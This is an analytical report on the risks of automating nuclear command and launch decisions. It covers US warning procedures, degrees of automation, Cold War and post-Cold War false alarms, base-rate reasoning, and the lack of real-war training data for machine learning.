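# Risks of Automating Nuclear Launch Decisions

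## How a nuclear launch decision is made and which steps machines already do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide on a response, and order or prevent the use of its own weapons. It consists of sensors, people, computers and the links between them. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, when the United States connected its early warning and air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks. Armed forces are now considering where else to use artificial intelligence (AI). A machine's error, or a person's misplaced trust in a machine, could lead to a launch that nobody would have ordered had they known the facts.

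In the extreme case, a computer fires missiles by itself, but a leader could also order a launch in good faith because of a false signal, a wrong assessment or a badly framed recommendation. Knowing who does what between the first alarm and the launch helps show where such errors could enter. Most of what outsiders know concerns the American process, because the United States has published more about this than other nuclear powers have.

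The launch chain runs through a network that grew by additions over decades and never had a single design, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they must meet what planners call the "always/never" requirement: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off or leave their launchers by accident or without authority. These demands conflict, because a lock that makes an unauthorised launch harder is also one more thing that can fail when a valid order is given. Automation creates a similar conflict, since a system that carries orders faster through damaged links will carry a mistaken order just as fast.

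### From the first signal to the crews

Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System first detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor within minutes of liftoff, while the missile is still under power. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile as it coasts through the middle of its flight.

Warning centres then have to work out what the sensors have detected. The fullest public description of this comes from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a partly blacked-out copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

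STRATCOM divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch or nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means using the launch point and heading to determine whether the missile threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres by data link or voice. Operators can lower sensitivity to reduce false reports, but according to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

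The balance between speed and accuracy depends on the target. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders want the fastest possible report and knowingly accept more false ones. For an attack on North America, the standard is "unambiguous" warning. Both kinds of warning rely on the same satellites and main ground station, so a fault in either could affect both. Hayes also describes a small human check in the regional system. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions before a missile report goes out, but in a crisis the site commander may cut that to one.

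NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, makes the assessment for North America. It validates the event and warns both governments. If the event looks like an attack, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior officers, who describe the attack and explain the options. A companion Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority describes the next steps. The president alone decides, and although advisers may argue, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A military aide stays close by with a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. The president then reads codes from a card known as the "biscuit" to prove their identity, and the order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM.

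The order reaches crews in missile silos, bombers and submarines as an emergency action message. STRATCOM treats the crews as a component with a measurable reliability, which is the probability that a crew receives a valid message and completes every action needed to commit the weapon. This probability measures the "always" half of the requirement. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* explains that testing it means running the whole sequence, from sending the message to releasing the weapon.

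All of this has to happen within the flight time of a missile. One fired from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. By some analysts' estimate, this leaves the president under ten minutes to understand the warning, compare the possible responses and choose one. The Congressional Research Service gives no figures for the other steps and does not say which flight time the estimate assumes. If it assumes 30 minutes, the other steps take about 20, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could land before the president had any time to decide.

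The government keeps the contents of the war plans and the codes secret, but it also withholds facts that matter more for judging automation. STRATCOM scores its regional warning system on ten measures, and all ten are blacked out in the released instruction. The exact method by which warning would continue if both main processing sites failed is also blacked out. Outsiders can describe the procedure fairly well, but they have far less evidence about how often it errs.

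### Launch on warning and dual phenomenology

The ten-minute figure matters because the United States keeps the option of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. American officials and analysts often call this "launch under attack". Cold War planners wanted a president to be able to respond before most of the warheads arrived, because a large Soviet strike might have destroyed missiles in their silos or the command system itself.

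No president has to launch on warning. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and missiles on submarines might survive an attack on American soil, so a president could wait and still retaliate. Critics want to remove the option to launch on warning. They point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that launching within half an hour of any of them would have started a nuclear war. Defenders answer that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out Russian attack. Their answer is persuasive when a warning looks doubtful, but much less so when a false warning looks convincing, and a system that merges many signals into one clear picture could produce such a warning.

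The main technical guard against a false warning is dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, to both show an attack. Sunlight that causes a false reading in an infrared detector should not affect radar, and a faulty radar computer should not affect a satellite. Two infrared satellites watching the same plume from different angles, which STRATCOM calls stereo coverage, can locate it more precisely, but they work on the same physical principle, so the same error could affect both.

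Dual phenomenology takes time, because the satellite detects the motor burn at the start of the flight and the radar confirms the track only later. It governs the assessment that reaches the president, but the president can legally order a launch without this confirmation.

### Degrees of automation

"Automating" a launch decision can mean at least four things. At the lowest level, a computer processes data. STRATCOM's warning network sends each sensor report over a fast link and again over a slower one more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy. At the next level, a machine makes recommendations, such as rating an alarm as probably real or ranking the response options. At the third, a machine acts unless a person stops it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls this supervised autonomy. At the highest level, full autonomy, a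 machine acts for some period without anyone supervising it. The Soviet Perimeter system, meant to ensure retaliation after the leadership's death, went part of the way to full autonomy.

Even the lower degrees of automation on this scale can settle a decision, although public debate tends to focus on the highest. If software discards a track as noise, no officer ever considers it. A president with ten minutes to decide also has little to check an assessment against when software has merged a thousand inputs to produce it.

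How the software works matters as much as how much authority it has. In older systems, engineers write the rules by hand. A rule might tell the system to report a launch if a heat source is brighter than some threshold and climbs like a rocket. Horowitz and his colleagues note that militaries have used such programs in nuclear operations for decades, as airlines have in autopilots. These programs tend to be reliable in predictable settings but poor in situations their programmers did not foresee. When an alarm goes off, a person can at least read the rule to see why.

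In machine learning, a program derives its own rule from examples. Engineers give it many labeled recordings, say of missile launches and of harmless heat sources, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained program can detect patterns too subtle for a hand-written rule, but what it learns depends on the examples, and the reasons for any one answer are spread across too many numbers for an officer to inspect in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues list two further weaknesses: an adversary can craft inputs that make a network confidently wrong, or can tamper with the training data beforehand. They concluded in 2019 that such systems were not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has advanced enormously since then, but greater ability on other tasks does not by itself remove either weakness.

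### Where adoption stands in 2026

Published accounts of how much AI is already in nuclear command seem to contradict one another, largely because they define AI differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of an expert workshop, counts rule-based programs as "classic AI". By that definition, the United States already uses AI, for example to combine data for early warning. The summary adds that the military is probably exploring machine learning, and that any plans for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, are unclear. Three months later, Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) said there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant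 general who presumably knew about the rule-based software, so he almost certainly wasn't counting it as AI.

His statement looks too strong even for newer kinds of AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, had told the Senate that AI would be "central" to modernising NC3, with uses in data processing and decision support, while humans would still make the final decisions. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, go further and consider it highly likely that integration has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak support because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the command network.

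The best recent summary, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026), says nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is putting its effort into AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present warning system as semi-automated, with people interpreting what the sensors report. It also cites two efforts to change how people and machines divide this work. Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a plan in September 2026 to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss.

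The United States appears to be at the first degree of automation, data processing, and moving towards the second. Its stated policy keeps a human in the loop for the decision itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026 considered research uses less risky and the risk from decision support potentially extreme. Shanahan worries more about AI outside the nuclear system. An intelligence summary that a language model helped to write could shape a leader's view of a crisis without the leader knowing it.

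Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast system from the Cold War. China's system is simpler and has no old hardware to work around, so Saltini and colleagues expect that China could adopt new technology faster, though this is not evidence that it has. The Irregular Warfare Center cites a February 2026 analysis that documents a conventional use of AI in China, the management of warships. In November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both Russia and China disclose so little that the lack of evidence for more ambitious uses is mildly reassuring at best.

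### Why armed forces want more automation

Officials most often give speed as the reason for automation. If software shortened the time needed to assess an attack and send orders, the president might have longer to think. Manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which are harder to track and may arrive sooner, add to the time pressure. Yet participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop doubted that the president would get the time saved. Faster analysis could encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict. The participants also noted other ways to gain time, some perhaps less risky, and knew of no official American method for comparing them with AI. Giving up launch on warning would presumably be one, since it removes the deadline.

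The volume of data is a better argument for automation, at least for the lower degrees of it. Satellites, radars and intelligence services produce more data than analysts can read during a crisis, and machines are well suited to some of the checks. For example, software might prevent a false alarm by noticing that a sensor's readings have an odd pattern and that the "attack" is probably a fault.

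The age of the equipment is another reason to add AI. NC3 last had a major upgrade in the 1980s, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising it between 2025 and 2034. Engineers can add AI as they replace old systems, although much of the current hardware is too outdated to run it. The Air Force also wants AI to help with maintenance. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* reported in August 2026 that it wants a single AI interface to the Minuteman III missile's maintenance data, which is now scattered across about 60 systems. A mistake there could ground a missile or lead to a wasted repair, but this work is far removed from the launch decision.

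Fear of a disarming first strike could push a state furthest toward automating its launch decisions. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a government doubts its forces could retaliate after such a strike, the more likely it is to accept risky forms of automation. A state that expects to lose its leaders and communications in the opening minutes may prefer a machine that would retaliate without them, while a state confident in its submarines can wait for a person to decide. Rivals' progress in finding hidden missiles would strengthen the preference for a machine.

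None of these motives is evidence that the automated step would work well. That depends on whether the machine can be right about a kind of attack that has never happened, and whether the people who rely on it will notice when it is wrong.

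## False alarms, and how likely an alarm is to be real

American warning officers routinely sorted out false signs of attack during the Cold War. In 1979 they held 1,544 conference calls about harmless sensor readings and equipment changes, and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats. Hart and Goldwater reported these figures to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

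NORAD's commander could escalate a doubtful case to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Four of these conferences took place in those eighteen months. The next step, a "missile attack conference" with the president, had never taken place. So nearly every false sign of attack was dismissed at the lowest level. The few that went further, and two later alarms in Russia, are the best evidence of how a machine can wrongly report an attack and how people discover the error.

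### NORAD, November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The false warning came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. Computers automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was false.

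The most useful account is a report that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter within two weeks of the alarm. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it with little comment in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong. Their direct links to some of the sensors bypassed NORAD's computers. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's screens.

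Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a threat assessment conference judged it false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces went on alert. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had some reason to play the event down, but his specific statement to the president soon afterward is better evidence than a retelling forty years later.

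The false alarm came from software that simulated an attack. It was being used to test NORAD's new computers and crossed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody fully explained, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. Newspapers had incorrectly reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure, and was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

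Brown assured Carter that new restrictions on the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days. On 5 March 1980, a radar's computer processed a simulated target as a real one. On 6 March, an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. A general was monitoring each test, and staff recognised both errors immediately, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Neither error led to any military reaction.

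A fixed rule to launch whenever NORAD's display showed a mass raid would have started a nuclear war on 9 November, unless the rule also required a matching signal directly from the satellites or radars.

### NORAD, June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed Soviet land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

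The fault was in the communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. A chip in the device that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's analysis computer was working correctly the whole time, and NORAD's staff had no display showing what they were sending out.

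Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. Air Force personnel interviewed by Hart and Goldwater gave three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were getting different numbers. The last two would not have helped in November, when every screen showed the same well-designed attack.

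SAC's duty officer was following a fixed rule to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of missile attack. Hart and Goldwater defend the result as prudent, since bombers have only minutes to escape and their engines can easily be shut off again. But SAC afterwards changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting them.

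Other standing procedures also ran automatically. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, the crew of the president's airborne command post at Andrews Air Force Base "automatically" began preparing for an emergency take-off and had taxied into position before the Pentagon told them to hold. The Pacific Command's equivalent aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

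On 6 June NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced the false warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some SAC crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip but could not make it fail again in later tests.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. But witnesses from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true if those reactions were aircraft take-offs. The evidence from June 1980 supports Hart and Goldwater about a launch, because everyone with authority over one had either rejected the data or never been asked.

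### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms probably has the wrong date. Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles (220 in some versions). Odom called again and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

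This call probably came during the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. The National Security Archive in 2012 and Inter Press Service both place it on 9 November 1979, and UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m. But that alarm sounded shortly before eleven in the morning in Washington, when Brzezinski would hardly have been asleep. The missile counts also fit June better. A chip that turned zeros into 2s could produce 220 and 2,200 (though not 250), while the National Security Archive elsewhere puts the November display at 1,400 missiles. Odom was also listening to the Pentagon's conference call on the night of 3 June, and described it as "eerie".

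So June 1980 is the more likely date, but the story has weaknesses whichever date is right. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the fact sheet Brzezinski circulated in June does not mention a call. A warning that grew over three telephone calls also fits badly with command posts having rejected the data within minutes. The claim that Brzezinski came close to calling Carter rests on his own memory.

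A better-documented night call went to Odom at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. He described it to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). One of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call, which would have included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

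A program that followed the procedure would have escalated. Odom pointed out that the president could have been on the line instantly, with four or five minutes left and only uncertain data. The cause was also hard to establish. Two days later Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that a falling Soviet space object looked less and less likely to be the cause, partly because the software was supposed to recognise such objects. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless listed the cause as a rocket body about to re-enter the atmosphere.

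That autumn, Odom argued in a memo against launching Minuteman missiles on electronic warning, because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack (National Security Archive, 2019).

### Petrov and the Oko satellites, September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 1983 is more famous than any of the American ones but much less well documented. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south of Moscow for the Oko satellite early warning system, which had entered service only the year before. The system's computers reported that the United States had launched one Minuteman missile, then four more, and gave the warning the highest reliability rating. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September,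 killing all 269 people on board.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived. Investigators traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Oko's designers had tried to avoid this kind of error by having the satellites view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night, the sun, the clouds and a satellite were positioned so that the satellite picked up the reflected sunlight anyway.

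In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his judgment. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the warning system because it was new. Ground radars also showed nothing, but this was weak evidence because real missiles would have needed several more minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. Petrov said he was never certain and put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

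General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence forces, described the alarm publicly in the 1990s. His account corroborates the alarm, its cause and Petrov's part in it. Petrov's reasoning and doubts are known only from what he said years later. Neither man's testimony can support the popular claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war. Officers on the General Staff would still have had to accept his report, and they could have waited for radar to confirm it. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a single source of data could never have led to a decision to launch, though Russia has an interest in people believing this.

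Under a fixed rule to pass on every satellite warning with the top reliability rating, the Soviet leadership would have received a report that an attack was under way. Nobody outside Russia knows what the leadership would have done. A rule that required radar confirmation would have stopped the warning from being passed on, but waiting for radar would have taken several minutes.

A rule based on Petrov's reasoning, under which a machine rejects any attack too small to make sense, would have worked in 1983 but would have supported the false alarm of November 1979. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the 1979 alarm had all the marks of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

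### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Russian early warning radar near Murmansk detected a large rocket rising from the direction of the Norwegian coast. The radar had correctly detected a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket climbed to about 1,450 kilometres, and the early part of its flight resembled that of a Trident missile launched from an American submarine.

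Russian officers took a single missile seriously because one warhead exploding high above the country could blind its radars before a larger attack. Petrov had assumed that a real attack would involve many missiles, and both views are reasonable. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said it was the first time he had used his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes, the officers tracking the rocket saw that it was heading north, away from Russia, and satellites watching the American missile fields showed no launches.

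Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. It is uncertain how close Russia came to a decision on nuclear launch. Yeltsin announced that he had used the briefcase, but some specialists on Russia's nuclear forces suspect that he exaggerated the episode.

An infrared satellite with a view of Andøya would have confirmed a rocket launch, so a second kind of sensor would not have settled this case. The useful facts were the rocket's destination and who had launched it. A rule requiring a track that ended on Russian soil would have dismissed the alarm, but only after several minutes of flight.

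Something similar had happened to the Americans in March 1980, when their sensors detected four real missiles that Soviet submarines had fired from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The possible impact area of one track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House memo held by the National Security Archive. A conference met and ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

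### Working out the odds

Officers in all these cases had to judge how likely it was that the alarm in front of them was real. How often the system catches a real attack does not answer that question. The answer also depends on how often attacks happen compared with false alarms, which is where the base rate comes in. Bayes' rule combines the two. In yearly rates it takes a simple form:

Chance that an alarm is real = (attacks per year × share detected) ÷ (attacks per year × share detected + false alarms per year)

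Suppose that attacks happen once a century on average, that the system detects 99% of them, and that it produces a convincing false alarm once every ten years. All the inputs in this calculation are illustrative. The system then produces 0.0099 real alarms and 0.1 false alarms a year. The chance that an alarm is real is 0.0099 ÷ 0.1099, or about 9%, even though the system detects nearly every attack.

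If a second sensor also detects 99% of attacks and independently confirms only one false alarm in 1,000, real attacks trigger both sensors 0.0098 times a year and errors trigger both 0.0001 times a year. The chance that an alarm is real therefore rises to about 99% when both sensors report it, which is the rationale for dual phenomenology.

This result depends heavily on the sensors' false alarms being independent. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, these shared errors alone produce a false double alarm once a century, as often as attacks occur. The chance that a double alarm is real then falls to about one half.

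| Illustrative case | Real alarms per year | False alarms per year | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0099 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 0.0098 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| Two sensors, one false alarm in ten shared | 0.0098 | 0.0101 | 49% |
| One sensor, in a crisis | 0.99 | 0.1 | 91% |
| One sensor, in a crisis that also multiplies false alarms by ten | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |

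Historical counts help show whether one false alarm in ten years is a reasonable assumption. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, or about 0.4 a year, and that NORAD's commander had assessed every one as no attack. At that rate, the formula would give a 2% to 3% chance that a single-sensor alarm is real. At the rate of the four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, the chance would be below 0.5%. These counts include alarms that looked doubtful from the start, so the estimates apply better to the first moments of an alarm than to one that has survived some checking.

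The same reasoning explains why the crews in 1979 and 1980 were so reassured when a second sensor showed nothing. Under the illustrative figures, and assuming the sensors' errors are independent, an alarm on one sensor has about one chance in a thousand of being real if the other is working and shows nothing. Officers reasoned this way without calculating the odds. When a computer mistake at a radar set off a conference in June 1978, Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had been very unlikely from the start, because that radar came late in the warning sequence and other sensors should have seen real missiles first.

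### When sensors share a cause

Engineers call an error that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. The cases above contain at least two kinds.

In the first NORAD alarm, in November 1979, the sensors worked properly, but false data entered at a point where their reports were combined. Anyone who looked only at NORAD's display saw what appeared to be a fully confirmed attack. Satellites and radars detect missiles by different physical means, but this gave no protection there because the test scenario could simulate the output of both. Separate wiring that carried raw sensor data to SAC and the Pentagon protected the United States, but it did not cover every sensor. Hart and Goldwater explain that only the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watch for submarine-launched missiles, reported directly to all four command posts. Data from the remaining sensors, including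 the northern radars that would track Soviet land-based missiles, reached the other posts only through NORAD.

Software that merges sensor data, such as the system the Defense Innovation Unit is planning, could recreate this weakness. If officers see only the merged result, having a second sensor doesn't protect them against errors introduced by the merging. To catch those errors, they would need to keep the separate feeds and have time to look at them.

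The Norwegian rocket is an example of a common cause of error outside the warning system. Every sensor that works properly will detect a real rocket, even a harmless one, so adding sensors makes the false alarm more credible.

Nobody knows what share of false alarms has a common cause, and the calculation depends on that share more than on almost anything else. An alarm has about a 50% chance of being real if the share is one in ten, and about a 90% chance if it is one in a hundred. With seven false alarms in eighteen years, or even four serious ones in eighteen months, the record is far too short to show which share is closer to the truth.

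### The judgment no sensor supplies

The first number in the formula, the rate of attacks, is not based on data, because no state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear-armed state. Engineers can at least test a radar for false alarms, but the figure of one attack a century is a political judgment about what Moscow or Washington intends.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a severe crisis. If attacks came at a rate of one a year, or roughly a 4% chance during a two-week confrontation, an alarm from the same single sensor, with the same error rates, would be real about 91% of the time. Whether an officer should treat an alarm as probably real or probably false therefore depends on whether the officer believes the country is in such a crisis or in normal times.

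An officer who misjudges the politics can badly misread an alarm. If the officer assumes a rate of one attack a year when the true rate is still one a century, they will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real when the right figure is 9%. A second sensor that stays silent is also less reassuring in a crisis, because at the higher attack rate there is still about a 9% chance that the attack is real.

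A launch system would need this number too. Its designers could fix it in advance, which would mean making the political judgment years before the event, or they could let the system adjust it from intelligence reports and signs of military activity. These signals are hardest to read in a crisis, when forces leave their bases, both sides hold exercises and test missiles, and jamming or a cyberattack may disrupt sensors. If false alarms also become ten times as common, the 91% falls back to about 50%.

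One side's precautions can also look threatening to the other. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a protest, citing reports that American forces had gone on alert without Carter or Brown being told. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the United States could not really fault the Soviets for worrying, and was disturbed by American complacency about false alerts. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might read an American alert as preparation for an attack and respond in kind. An unnamed defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

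Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these alarms, argued that the outcome might have been worse if one of them had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Officers quickly recognised the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false, but they did so in fairly favourable conditions, with no immediate confrontation and with working sensors that showed no incoming missiles. Petrov's alarm came at a much worse time, which is a good reason to take it seriously even though so much of the story depends on him.

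### What better processing could prevent

People contributed to several of these false alarms, so the record does not show careful people repeatedly rescuing the world from bad machines. A person gave the wrong instruction about the switch in Australia, and people failed to pass on Norway's notice. A person may also have let the test scenario into the live system in November 1979. In June 1980 the SAC controller sent crews to their bombers after NORAD had said it saw nothing.

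Fairly simple software would have helped in several of these cases. After June 1980, NORAD added programs that checked each outgoing message against its input. It also added an error-detecting code, in which the sender attaches a check value calculated from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that the message changed on the way. NORAD also stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. A program that compared NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds could have flagged both of the big American alarms within seconds, perhaps before any crews started their engines.

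Similar fixes are possible for the later alarms. Software can calculate when sunlight will strike clouds at an angle that could cause a false alarm, and lower the rating of satellite warnings at those times. It can also check a new track against a list of announced launches, if someone has entered the list. These fixes would give people better alarms to judge without requiring a machine to recommend a launch.

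But each of these fixes addresses a cause engineers already know. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) called the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable and credited NORAD with sensible repairs, including a separate test centre that cost $16 million. However, it said of the March 1980 alarm that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Four years later the GAO found that false events were still occurring.

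Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers who had dealt so well with stray data could have handled a real attack that came after such data. Software that learns to discard odd signals would face the same problem, and an enemy might try to exploit it.

Fewer false alarms would make each alarm more believable. If better processing cut the illustrative false-alarm rate from one in ten years to one in a hundred, the chance that a single-sensor alarm in normal times was real would rise from 9% to about 50%. To reach 99% without a second sensor, the system could produce no more than about one false alarm in 10,000 years, but American missile warning has existed for less than seventy years.

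## What a machine cannot learn without data from nuclear war

In January 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI in nuclear command. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who argued against, said that there is, thankfully, no training data for nuclear war (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued in favour, conceded this but still wanted AI to sort sensor data and work out flight paths, so that people would have more time to consider a response.

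Scharre also accepted some automation, such as autopilots, because landing a plane is a repeatable task with good data, and a plane lands the same way in war as in peace. The two of them disagreed more about which tasks need data from nuclear war than about whether those data are missing.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile". After learning from labelled recordings, it gives each new recording a score, typically between 0 and 1. A score above some threshold raises an alarm.

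To estimate how well the program will do, engineers keep some of the labelled recordings out of its training and count its errors on them. If it gets 2 out of 1,000 wrong, they expect an error rate of about 0.2% in use. This works only if the events that occur in use resemble the ones in the recordings they kept out. The estimate does not cover a kind of event that is missing from all the labelled recordings.

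*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, points out that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some ground truth, meaning an independently known right answer, to compare it with. Without data from nuclear war, engineers have neither examples to train a system on nor right answers to check its outputs against. Simulations and better learning methods can partly make up for the missing examples, but they do little to supply the right answers.

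### Which tasks have data

Data on single launches is plentiful. States regularly test missiles and put satellites into orbit, and recent wars have added many more launches. Grim (2025), in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, reports that the US Space Force's missile-warning unit tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. Analysts can usually label recordings of launches with confidence because they can later check whether the object landed or reached orbit.

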